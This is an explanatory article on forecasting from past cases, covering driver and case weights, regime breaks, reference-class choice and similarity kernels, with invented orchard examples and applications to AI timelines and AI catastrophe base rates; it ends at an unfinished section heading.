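# Weighting past cases in forecasting when their predictive value has changed

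## Forecasting from past cases, and why old cases can mislead

Forecasting from past cases means predicting an outcome from what happened in earlier, similar situations. Weather forecasters have used old weather maps, publishers use the sales of earlier books, and people predicting when very capable AI will arrive use earlier inventions and AI models. The method doesn't require a theory of why things happen, but the past cases must have worked in roughly the way the new one will. This condition often fails because equipment, institutions and habits change after the cases are recorded. The forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give an old case.

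### The procedure on a small example

In an invented example, it is May of year 8 and an apple grower wants to predict the autumn harvest. Each spring for seven years, the grower has recorded the winter rainfall and the number of frost nights during blossom. This year there were 200 mm of rain and 5 frost nights.

| Year | Frost nights | Winter rain (mm) | Harvest (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 180 | 62 |
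| 2 | 1 | 210 | 90 |
| 3 | 6 | 150 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 240 | 66 |
| 5 | 1 | 160 | 88 |
| 6 | 2 | 250 | 94 |
| 7 | 0 | 200 | 91 |

The harvest of year 8 is the *target case*, the case whose outcome the grower is forecasting. Frost and rain are *drivers*, measured conditions that the grower believes help to predict the outcome. An *analogue* is a past case that the forecaster uses as evidence about the target case. The *case library* is all the past cases that a stated rule admits as possible analogues. Here the rule is "every harvest with both readings", which admits seven. The grower thinks frost matters far more than rain, and so averages the harvests of years 1, 3 and 4, the years with about 5 frost nights. The forecast is 60 tonnes.

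That number depends on two sorts of weight, which people often confuse. A *driver weight* applies to a column of the table and is how much a difference in that driver counts when judging how similar two cases are. The grower ignored rain, so frost had all the driver weight. If rain had had all of it instead, the closest years would have been 7, 2 and 1, and the forecast would have been 81 tonnes. A *case weight* applies to a row and is how much that past case counts in the final forecast. The grower might give half the case weight to year 1, which matches this spring's frost exactly, and a quarter each to years 3 and 4, for a forecast of 60.5 tonnes. A grower who learns that frost no longer does much harm can cut the driver weight of frost and keep all seven years. Cutting the case weights of the early years instead would also lose what those years show about rain.

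In practice, forecasters often refine one sort of weight and keep the other simple. Landsberg, Barnes and Newman (2025), in *AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction*, trained a neural network to learn driver weights for forecasts a few weeks ahead, so that mismatches in some parts of the globe count more than mismatches elsewhere. The selected analogues then all count equally. Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, also gave closer analogues larger case weights, and their weighted groups forecast significantly better than the single closest analogue.

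Weighting cases unevenly reduces the information they provide. The *effective number of cases* is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted set. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, it is about 2.7, so the grower has slightly less information than three equally weighted years would provide.

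### Where the method comes from

According to *The prediction of future from the past*, weather forecasters until the First World War largely matched the day's map against patterns they remembered. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz put the idea into mathematical form in 1969, but he used it to study the limits of forecasting rather than to make forecasts. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart, and the speed at which they do so limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Lorenz hoped to measure that speed from real pairs of similar days.

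Lorenz used five years of twice-daily data on the heights of three pressure surfaces, at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, he compared more than 400,000 pairs of states from the same time of year in different years, and even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

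*Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) explains why he was bound to fail. If a system has $d$ quantities that vary independently and the library holds $L$ cases, the typical distance to the $k$-th best analogue is roughly $(k/L)^{1/d}$. Halving that distance therefore takes $2^d$ times as many cases, or 8 times as many for three quantities and about a million times as many for twenty. Landsberg and colleagues cite an estimate that matching the flow over a whole hemisphere would take more than $10^{30}$ years of data. Forecasters have responded by matching on fewer quantities and by averaging many imperfect analogues.

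The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reached a similar method by studying human error. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defense research agency, separated evidence about the particular case from the record of outcomes in similar cases, and argued that people rely on evidence about the particular case even when there is little of it. Planners who think through the steps of their own project underestimate how long it will take, because each possible delay looks unlikely and they fail to add the delays up. The remedy is to ask first how long such projects usually take. A *reference class* is a set of past cases treated as alike, whose record of outcomes serves as a first estimate.

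Kahneman and Tversky suggested starting from the average of past cases and moving towards an expert's estimate only as far as the expert's accuracy justifies. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000, and that the editor, shown two manuscripts, would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the rule converts the 80% into an index of accuracy, $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. The forecast then moves that fraction of the way from the average towards the editor's estimate: $4{,}000 + 0.6 \times 8{,}000 = 8{,}800$ copies. They offered the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also described some problems as "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to start from, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia.

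Lorenz starts from the past cases that most closely match the new one, while Kahneman and Tversky start from the whole class of comparable cases. Both approaches depend on the assumption that what held in the past cases will hold in the new one.

### How a driver's predictive value changes

Suppose that before year 5 the grower installed fans, which pull warmer air down onto the blossom on frosty nights. A *regime* is a period in which the relation between drivers and outcome stays roughly the same, and a *break* is the point at which one regime gives way to another. The fans mark a break, with years 1 to 4 in the old regime and years 5 to 7 in the new one. A driver can lose or change its predictive value in several ways, and they damage the old cases differently:

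- Its effect weakens or reverses. Fans that save part of the blossom leave frost with a smaller effect than before; a wet winter that used to help the trees may harm them once the grower replants with a variety prone to root rot.
- The general level of outcomes shifts while the driver's effect stays the same. A second field adds 30 tonnes to every harvest, after frosty springs and mild ones alike.
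- The driver stops varying. After three mild springs in a row, the recent harvests contain no information about hard frost.
- The mechanism behind it switches off. The date on which the river ice melts predicts when grain reaches a northern town, until a railway opens.
- Its measurement changes. The grower moves the thermometer from a hollow to a hilltop and counts fewer frosts in the same weather.

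The relation may also never have been real. *The Discovery of Global Warming* quotes a 1941 US Weather Bureau publication on some 50 reported climate cycles, each put forward by someone convinced they had found a particular rhythm. Many meteorologists saw only random fluctuation. If a cycle was only random fluctuation, no real relation ended when it stopped predicting the climate, and the old cases never contained the evidence people saw in them. Forecasters need a statistical test to distinguish a relation that has ended from one that never existed, and the test often requires more data than they have.

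A shift in level is usually the easiest kind to correct. Landsberg and colleagues subtract the long-term warming trend from their temperature data before they look for analogues, so a warm week in the 1940s can still match a warm week today. AI has a similar shift in *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that the amount needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Forecasters who don't correct for this when using an old model as a guide will greatly underestimate what a new model with the same training compute can do.

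Other changes are harder to undo. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training; lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage. But it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Measuring capability therefore requires a separate measure, such as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into a single scale so that models from different years can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method for combining them.

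IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and about 0.904, while their scores climbed from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a forecaster ranking it against o3 by loss would have put the two in the wrong order. The two models also differed in their second stage of training, so this one pair doesn't show that lower loss makes models worse. Nor should a forecaster stop using loss for good. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss on OpenAI's published curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

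Even when a driver has varied, past cases may reveal little about its effect if it has only changed steadily over time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. The *time horizon* of AI systems, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate, also grew at a constant rate. Because both grew steadily, forecasters cannot use this record alone to separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grew steadily over those years.

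Time horizons also show how a change in measurement can make old figures misleading. When the evaluation nonprofit METR enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, it re-estimated models it had already measured (METR, 2026). One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who joined old figures to new ones would have mistaken part of that revision for progress. Models can also exceed the range a measure covers. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

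### Old cases add information and error

The three years that best match this spring's frost at the orchard average 60 tonnes, but they all predate the fans. The three years since the fans were installed average 91 tonnes, but none of them had a hard frost. Averaging all seven years gives 78 tonnes, a figure that depends mostly on how many frosty years the library happens to contain.

The grower can make a better forecast by using the parts of the old record that still apply. Year 2, a mild year before the fans were installed, produced 90 tonnes, much like the mild years since, so the general level of the harvest has probably not changed. In the old frosty years, hard frost reduced the harvest from unprotected trees by about 30 tonnes. If trials elsewhere suggest that fans prevent half the damage, the expected loss is about 15 tonnes and the forecast is about 75 tonnes. The grower could not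 have worked this out from the old years alone or the recent years alone.

Platzer and colleagues say that using many analogues instead of one makes a forecast less sensitive to noise but risks more bias. An earlier paper, *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020), splits an analogue's error into a part due to its imperfect resemblance to the case being forecast and a part due to a difference in the rules the two follow. To a first approximation, the second part is the same for every analogue from the old regime, so averaging a hundred of them makes the forecast look more precise without reducing that part of the error.

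Keeping only recent cases creates the opposite problem, because there may be only three of them, or they may all come from mild springs. Kahneman and Tversky described a related trade-off in choosing a reference class. The broadest class gives the best estimate of the spread of outcomes but may be too mixed to compare with the case at hand, while a narrow class allows the closest comparison but may contain no outcome like the one that will occur. They also warned that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and will admit that "all bets are off" if those conditions change. A range of outcomes that rests on such an assumption is too narrow, whichever cases were used to produce it.

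Testing each choice on past outcomes helps, but the kind of test matters. A *hindcast* "forecasts" a past outcome using a method built after that outcome was known, while a *real-time forecast* is issued before the outcome is known. Landsberg and colleagues tested their method for Southern California temperatures on historical weather and found the most skill with 1,500 analogues; on simulated weather, the best number was 2,000. A real-time forecaster would have had to choose the number before knowing the outcomes. Dating a break poses the same problem. Epoch AI places one in April 2024, after which the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast, but a forecaster in May 2024 had almost no later data from which to detect it.

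An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and *takeoff speed* is how fast capability or the economy grows once AI has reached a stated level. Past cases are especially hard to weight in both kinds of forecast because there are few of them and change is fast. METR re-estimated only 14 models on its new tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. What is being forecast also has no exact precedent, so every past case, whether an old invention or last year's model, differs from it in some way that could matter.

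## Choosing which past cases to include

The apple grower's rule, "every harvest with both readings", was easy to write because there was only one orchard with seven harvests. Most forecasters have to assemble their own set of past cases, and the cases they leave out can change the forecast as much as the weights they give to the rest.

### Building the case library

A forecaster who chooses past cases after learning how they turned out can unknowingly pick the ones that suit a favoured answer.

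1. Fix the outcome and the date by which it has to happen. The date excludes past cases that are too recent to have an outcome. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by relying on a single analogue, the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

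2. Write the inclusion rule before looking at outcomes. An analyst whom a potential investor had asked to appraise a planned railway started from 475 transport projects and kept the 62 comparable rail projects, according to strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*. Forecasters had significantly overestimated demand in 53 of the 62. "Comparable" leaves room for judgement, so it helps if several people settle the list. Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, advises in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that the whole team, including the top decision maker, agree on the cases before anyone shows them the answer.

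3. Search for failures as well as successes. Bankrupt companies drop out of many financial databases. Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, compiled records of company growth and profits for investors. Most of the records go back to 1950 and include dead companies, as the extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin* explains.

4. Record the regime each case belongs to. In 2008 the racehorse Big Brown had won the first two races of the American Triple Crown, and the betting odds implied a 77% chance of winning the third. Over 130 years about 40% of horses in that position had succeeded, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Why We Make Bad Decisions* (2010). But *The Outside View* splits the record at 1950: nearly 90% succeeded before then, and only 3 of 20 afterwards, perhaps because of better breeding and larger fields. The 40% describes neither period. Big Brown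 finished last, though one race can't show which figure was right.

5. Merge cases that are not independent. Ten rail forecasts that one consultancy made with the same faulty method are closer to one case than to ten. If every pair of $n$ cases has a correlation of $\rho$, their average carries as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent cases. For ten cases with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8. The simplest remedy is to average the ten and enter them in the library as a single case.

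### How missing failures change a base rate

Kahneman worked on a team that was designing a school course in decision making. As Green and Armstrong retell the story, the members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague experienced in such projects how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. If he had asked only how long finished projects took, he would have had a good time estimate but no warning that the team might never finish.

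Leaving out failures raises the estimated base rate. Suppose that 50 teams have tried to build a new kind of engine and that 10 of them had one working within twenty years, a success rate of 20%. Histories of technology cover all 10 successes, but the forecaster has to look for the 40 failures, and each one missed pushes the estimate further above 20%.

| Share of failures found | Cases in the library | Successes | Apparent success rate |
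|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Half | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| A quarter | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| None | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If $r$ is the true success rate and $q$ is the share of failures that the search finds, the apparent rate is $r/(r+q(1-r))$. The number of teams doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger library doesn't reduce the bias. If the true rate is 20%, a search that finds a quarter of the failures gives an apparent rate of 50%, even with 500 teams. With accidents, the search tends to understate the success rate instead, because the news reports crashes but not safe journeys.

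### Asking experts for analogues

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who use analogies without a procedure find one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) used eight real conflicts to test a procedure meant to prevent this.

Experts read a description of up to two pages for each conflict, with a list of three to six possible outcomes. The researchers disguised conflicts that had already ended and threw out responses from anyone who recognised one. Some experts just chose an outcome. Others first described as many analogues as they could, listed how each was similar to and different from the target case, and rated its similarity from 0 to 10. They also marked the listed outcome closest to how each analogue had ended.

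An administrator then turned the expert's answers into a forecast by adopting the outcome of the highest-rated analogue. If two analogues tied, the administrator chose the outcome with more support among the expert's analogues. In one completed questionnaire, about a hostile bid for a telecommunications company, the expert rated a bank takeover 8, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of facilities 3. The bank takeover's outcome was closest to "succeeded at about the offer price", so that became the forecast, and the other two analogues had no influence.

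| Conflict | Chance (%) | Unaided experts correct (%) | Structured analogies correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee contesting a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considering new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker courting a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
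| Two countries disputing river water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses demanding higher pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but about three-quarters of the net gain came from the athletes' dispute and the water dispute. Eight conflicts are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

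Accuracy rose with the number of analogues an expert could recall, from 38% for those with one to 56% for those with two or more. It reached 60% among experts who had at least two and direct experience of the closest one. That figure comes from only 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can recall several such cases from their own lives may understand these conflicts better. But specialists with five or more years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, and discussing the problem with colleagues didn't help either.

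Experts often failed to use their own evidence. After listing analogues, they made their own forecasts, and 42% of these were correct, compared with 46% for the administrator's rule. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogues, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all 210 analogues, such as choosing the outcome with the highest total similarity, and each got only 39% or 40% right. In the weather research, by contrast, weighted groups beat the single closest analogue. Averaging helps when the additional cases are nearly as good as the best one. A weather archive may hold many days that match about equally well, whereas an expert's second analogue may be much worse than the first, as in the telecommunications example.

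### Weighting a whole class by similarity

Green and Armstrong's experts drew on memory, which is convenient but favours cases that are personal or famous. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, recommend assembling an unbiased reference class and then giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the target, while keeping the less similar ones. Lovallo and his colleagues ran two tests, one with investors and one with films.

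In the investor test, private-equity professionals described a current deal, including the steps to success and the return they expected. They then recalled two similar past deals, compared their quality with the current one and recorded their returns. According to Hedge Fund Alpha, the expected return on the current deal averaged almost 30%, while returns on the past deals averaged close to 20%. Nobody expected the current deal to earn less than the past deals they had chosen, and over 80% of those who had expected it to earn more lowered their forecast when given the chance.

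McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a private-equity exercise with a wider gap. The median expected return was about 50%, more than double that of the most similar investments. Results like these are good evidence that investors neglect comparable cases unless someone asks about them, but weaker evidence that asking makes forecasts more accurate, since a lower forecast is better only if the deal earns less.

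The film test compared forecasts with box-office revenue. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, report that ordinary moviegoers read brief summaries of 19 wide-release films, covering the plot and the stars, and rated how similar each was to earlier films. The forecast for a new film was the similarity-weighted average of the earlier films' revenues:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

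Here $y_i$ is the revenue of an earlier film and $s_i$ is its similarity rating. Suppose three earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $160 million, and moviegoers rated their similarity to the new one at 8, 5 and 2. The forecast is $76 million, while a plain average would give $100 million. A forecaster who calculates similarity from measured drivers, instead of asking people to rate it, must also choose how to scale the drivers and how to measure the distance between cases.

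On average these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were particularly good at identifying films that would earn little. In the McKinsey interview Lovallo describes a version that added the ratings to the usual regression variables, such as budget. It used a reference class of 40 films that matched the new film in genre, actors and story line, and its average error was 25%. A studio head told him that the studio's own error was 100%, but gave the example of a film that earns $50 million or $150 million after a forecast of $100 million, which is an error of 50% of the forecast. The improvement was therefore probably nearer twofold than fourfold, which fits the published result.

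The same studio head usually used one analogue and had never used more than two. Lovallo offered to forecast the studio's next films and charge only if the forecasts helped, but the studio head didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently. Lack of time is a weak reason for using so few analogues. McKinsey Quarterly reports that Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, assembled 53 counterinsurgencies resembling the war in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours.

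### One target case, many reference classes

A planned merger belongs to the class of all mergers, about 60% of which have failed to create value for the buyer, according to Mauboussin and colleagues. If the buyer pays in cash, it also belongs to the class of cash mergers, which tend to do better than those paid for in shares. The *reference class problem* is that one target case fits many classes with different records, and the facts of the case don't settle which to use.

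A forecaster who has many past outcomes can use them to help choose which cases to include. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) proposes choosing a separate group of peers for each company, so that the range of sales predicted from the group matches the range that occurred as closely as possible. Forecasters can't run that test for an event that has never happened, and the sharpest dispute about reference classes is about such an event.

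Forecasting from the record of similar cases is often called taking the *outside view*, and forecasting from the details of the case itself the *inside view*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to how people used the outside view in arguments about self-improving AI. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he accepts the experiments behind it. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they correctly said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. For a new student with a similar history, a forecaster could reasonably use the record and ignore the student's plans, because the past cases are numerous and resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another.

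Self-improving AI has no such record. One commenter classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the few earlier transitions to faster growth, such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well class it with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, which would make forecasts that resemble the past far too cautious. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that supported only vague predictions.

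An earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain*, imagines Plato arguing that life and death must generate each other because sleeping and waking do. When someone objects that life and death are different from sleeping and waking, Plato dismisses the objection as inside-view thinking.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never thought his growth figures settled the argument, and that he had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other reasons. He thought inside and outside views differed only in degree, with outside views using categories closer to the surface, such as economic growth, and inside views relying on longer chains of inference from ideas such as "intelligence". He suggested comparing how well each set of ideas had served other people who used it. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the labels, list the underlying events and ask how much one could learn from them about AI. He thought people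 in such arguments often look for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

The inclusion rule only partly prevents this, because someone can choose the rule with the conclusion in mind. Another remedy is to use several classes and weight each by its relevance. If three classes give probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined probability is 11.5%. People can still argue about the weights, but a critic can see that the third class contributes 8 of the 11.5 percentage points and can focus on whether it should be included.

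### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), used several classes in this way to estimate the risk from AI with superhuman general abilities. He argues that even when many classes are available, some are more plausible than others, and that the collection reveals which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low probability. For human extinction within fifty years, his classes gave these figures:

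| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one arose | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Harm from current AI systems | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% |

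The average for displaced species is more than a thousand times the average for known extinction threats. Depending on how the classes were combined, the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The share of humanity's current resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas-Groff concludes that the classes justify concern about AI, though most of them don't support a more than 50% chance of extinction.

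Choices within a class also affect the estimate. Using a geometric average, which gives much less influence to the largest figures, reduces the displaced-species estimate from 6.69% to 0.524%. He calls the exercise rough, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. For example, the weighted average for the share of the economy that AI might take over is 30.5%, below the lowest figure in that class, 34.3%.

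The estimated risk for the class of threatening inventions can depend heavily on whether related cases are merged. None of these inventions has caused human extinction, but a handful of safe outcomes doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, under which $n$ inventions without an extinction imply a risk of $0.5/(n+1)$ for the next one. Counting 81 separate inventions would give 0.61%, while merging them into seven broad categories would give 6.25%. These estimates are close to opposite ends of his range. Seven cases are also very weak evidence of safety, since even if each had carried a 48% risk, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all of them.

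No list of past threats to humanity can include one that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. Freitas-Groff notes that this selection by outcome may make natural threats look safer than they are. Forecasters can count the extinctions of other species without that bias, but must then assume that AI would affect people roughly as people have affected animals.

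## Turning similarity into weights

Lovallo's moviegoers judged the similarity of two films as a whole, but a forecaster who works from measured drivers has to calculate similarity. The forecaster first uses the driver weights to combine the differences between a past case and the target case into a single distance, then converts that distance into a case weight.

### Measuring the distance

A forecaster can't simply add 2 frost nights to 30 mm of rain, because the total would change if the rain gauge read in inches. Weather forecasters avoid this by dividing each difference by the driver's usual spread. The analog ensemble, a method popular for wind and solar power, starts from a computer model's forecast for one place. It finds earlier occasions when the same model issued a similar forecast, and uses the weather that followed as the new forecast. Hu, Cervone and colleagues (2021), in *Weather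 Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting*, give its distance formula, which in simpler symbols is

$$d = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{u=-r}^{r} (p_{j,u} - q_{j,u})^2}}{\sigma_j}$$

- $d$ is the distance between the new model forecast and an old one.
- $n$ is the number of drivers, such as wind speed, temperature and pressure, and $j$ numbers them.
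- $p_{j,u}$ and $q_{j,u}$ are the values of driver $j$ in the new and the old forecast, $u$ time steps from the central moment.
- $r$ is how many steps the formula covers on each side of that moment. It is usually 1, so the formula compares three moments.
- $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of driver $j$ in the old forecasts, roughly its typical distance from its own average.
- $w_j$ is the driver weight.

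Suppose the standard deviation is 2 nights for frost and 30 mm for rain, both driver weights are 1, and only one moment counts. A past year that differs by 2 nights of frost and 30 mm of rain is at a distance of $1 + 1 = 2$. Doubling the driver weight of frost increases the distance to 3.

The method depends on the computer model staying the same. Hu and colleagues warn that weather services keep updating their models, so a longer archive may not improve the forecast as much as expected.

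Another common version squares the scaled differences before adding them. If $x_j$ is the target's value of driver $j$ and $x_{ij}$ is the value in past case $i$, the squared distance is

$$D_i^2 = \sum_j w_j \left(\frac{x_j - x_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

One large mismatch counts for more here than several small ones.

### From distance to case weight

The simplest rule gives equal weight to the $k$ nearest cases and none to the rest. Its drawback is that a tiny change in one driver can replace the $k$th nearest case with the next one and make the forecast jump.

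A *kernel* avoids this by giving each case a weight that falls smoothly with distance. McDermott and Wikle (2015), in *A Model-Based Approach for Analog Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Forecasting*, used a Gaussian kernel to forecast soil moisture in Iowa from Pacific Ocean temperatures:

$$c_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the case weight and $h$, the *bandwidth*, sets how quickly the weight falls. A perfect match has a weight of 1, a case at distance $h$ has 0.61, and a case at three times that distance has 0.01. The forecast is the weighted average of past outcomes.

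A larger $k$ or $h$ makes the forecast steadier but gives more weight to cases that are less similar to the target. McDermott and Wikle applied the kernel only to the nearest cases and averaged over forecasts that used between 1 and 15 neighbours, rather than choosing a single number.

When the case weights don't add up to one, the effective number of cases is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

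If each outcome has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$, these errors give the weighted average a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, which doesn't include error from any other source.

### Why a driver's weight should follow its present effect

Suppose the outcome is a sum of effects, $y = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, plus chance. If each frost night costs 6 tonnes, a past year with two more frost nights than this spring had a harvest 12 tonnes too low to serve as a guide. In general, a mismatch in $x$ costs $b$ times that mismatch, so its square costs $b^2$ times the squared mismatch. The driver weight in the squared distance should therefore be $w_j = (b_j\sigma_j)^2$. The spread then cancels out:

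$$D_i^2 = \sum_j b_j^2 (x_j - x_{ij})^2$$

The distance is now in tonnes, and halving a driver's effect cuts its weight to a quarter. The analog ensemble's formula doesn't square each driver's term before adding them up, so the corresponding weight is $|b_j|\sigma_j$, and halving the effect halves the weight.

The effect that matters is the one in force when the target case occurs. Han and Lin (2026), in *Similarity-Based Prediction for Digital Twins*, write an old outcome as the number the forecaster wants, plus chance and the two errors described earlier, one from imperfect resemblance and one from changed rules. Write $m_{\text{now}}(x)$ for the outcome to expect from drivers $x$ today, $m_{\text{then}}(x)$ for the outcome to expect when the old case occurred, and $x^*$ for the target's drivers:

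$$y_i = m_{\text{now}}(x^*) + [m_{\text{now}}(x_i) - m_{\text{now}}(x^*)] + [m_{\text{then}}(x_i) - m_{\text{now}}(x_i)] + \varepsilon_i$$

The forecaster wants to estimate $m_{\text{now}}(x^*)$. The first bracket is the error from mismatched drivers, and it involves only today's relation. The second is the error from the changed relation, and the last term is chance. Driver weights can reduce the first error. To reduce the second, the forecaster has to correct old outcomes or discount cases by age or regime.

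The $b^2$ rule is only a guide. It doesn't account for mismatches that cancel, such as when a past year had more frost but also more helpful rain. And a forecaster who knew every $b$ exactly could correct each past outcome for its mismatches and wouldn't need a distance. Distances are useful when the effects are known only roughly or aren't additive.

### A worked example

In another invented orchard, a pear grower has five past harvests and wants to forecast the next one, after 200 mm of winter rain and 4 frost nights in spring. Each frost night reduces the harvest by 6 tonnes, and each extra 10 mm of rain adds 2 tonnes. A year with no frost and 200 mm of rain yields 100 tonnes. The harvest does not vary randomly, so the right forecast is $100 - 4 \times 6 = 76$ tonnes, but the grower knows only the two effects and the five harvests.

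Year A had the right amount of frost but 60 mm too little rain, which reduced the crop by 12 tonnes, so its squared distance is 144. With a bandwidth of 10 tonnes, its weight is $\exp(-144/200) = 0.487$. The last two columns show what happens when the grower installs fans that halve the effect of frost to 3 tonnes a night.

| Year | Frost nights | Rain (mm) | Harvest (tonnes) | Squared distance | Case weight | Squared distance with fans | Case weight with fans |
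|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 140 | 64 | 144 | 0.487 | 144 | 0.487 |
| B | 3 | 230 | 88 | 72 | 0.698 | 45 | 0.799 |
| C | 1 | 200 | 94 | 324 | 0.198 | 81 | 0.667 |
| D | 6 | 210 | 66 | 148 | 0.477 | 40 | 0.819 |
| E | 0 | 190 | 98 | 580 | 0.055 | 148 | 0.477 |

Without fans, the weighted forecast is 77.3 tonnes, based on an effective sample of 3.7 cases. Halving the bandwidth to 5 tonnes would cut the effective sample to 1.9 cases, with most of the weight on year B, and raise the forecast to 80.8 tonnes. A very large bandwidth would give the plain average, 82 tonnes.

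With fans, the forecast rises to 81.6 tonnes and the effective number of cases to 4.8. The three nearest cases change too, from B, A and D to D, B and C, which raises their average from 72.7 to 82.7. The forecasts rise because the mild years C and E gain weight. The same change could have lowered the forecasts if the distant years in the library had been frostier than the target.

The right answer with fans is 88 tonnes, so the weighted forecast is now 6.4 tonnes too low. Year D has the largest weight, but its harvest of 66 tonnes was reduced by frost damage that the fans would now prevent. If the grower restates every old harvest with half its frost damage and keeps the new weights, the forecast becomes 90.7 tonnes. The effective number of cases doesn't reveal the problem, because it rose even as the uncorrected harvests became worse guides.

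### Setting driver weights by judgment

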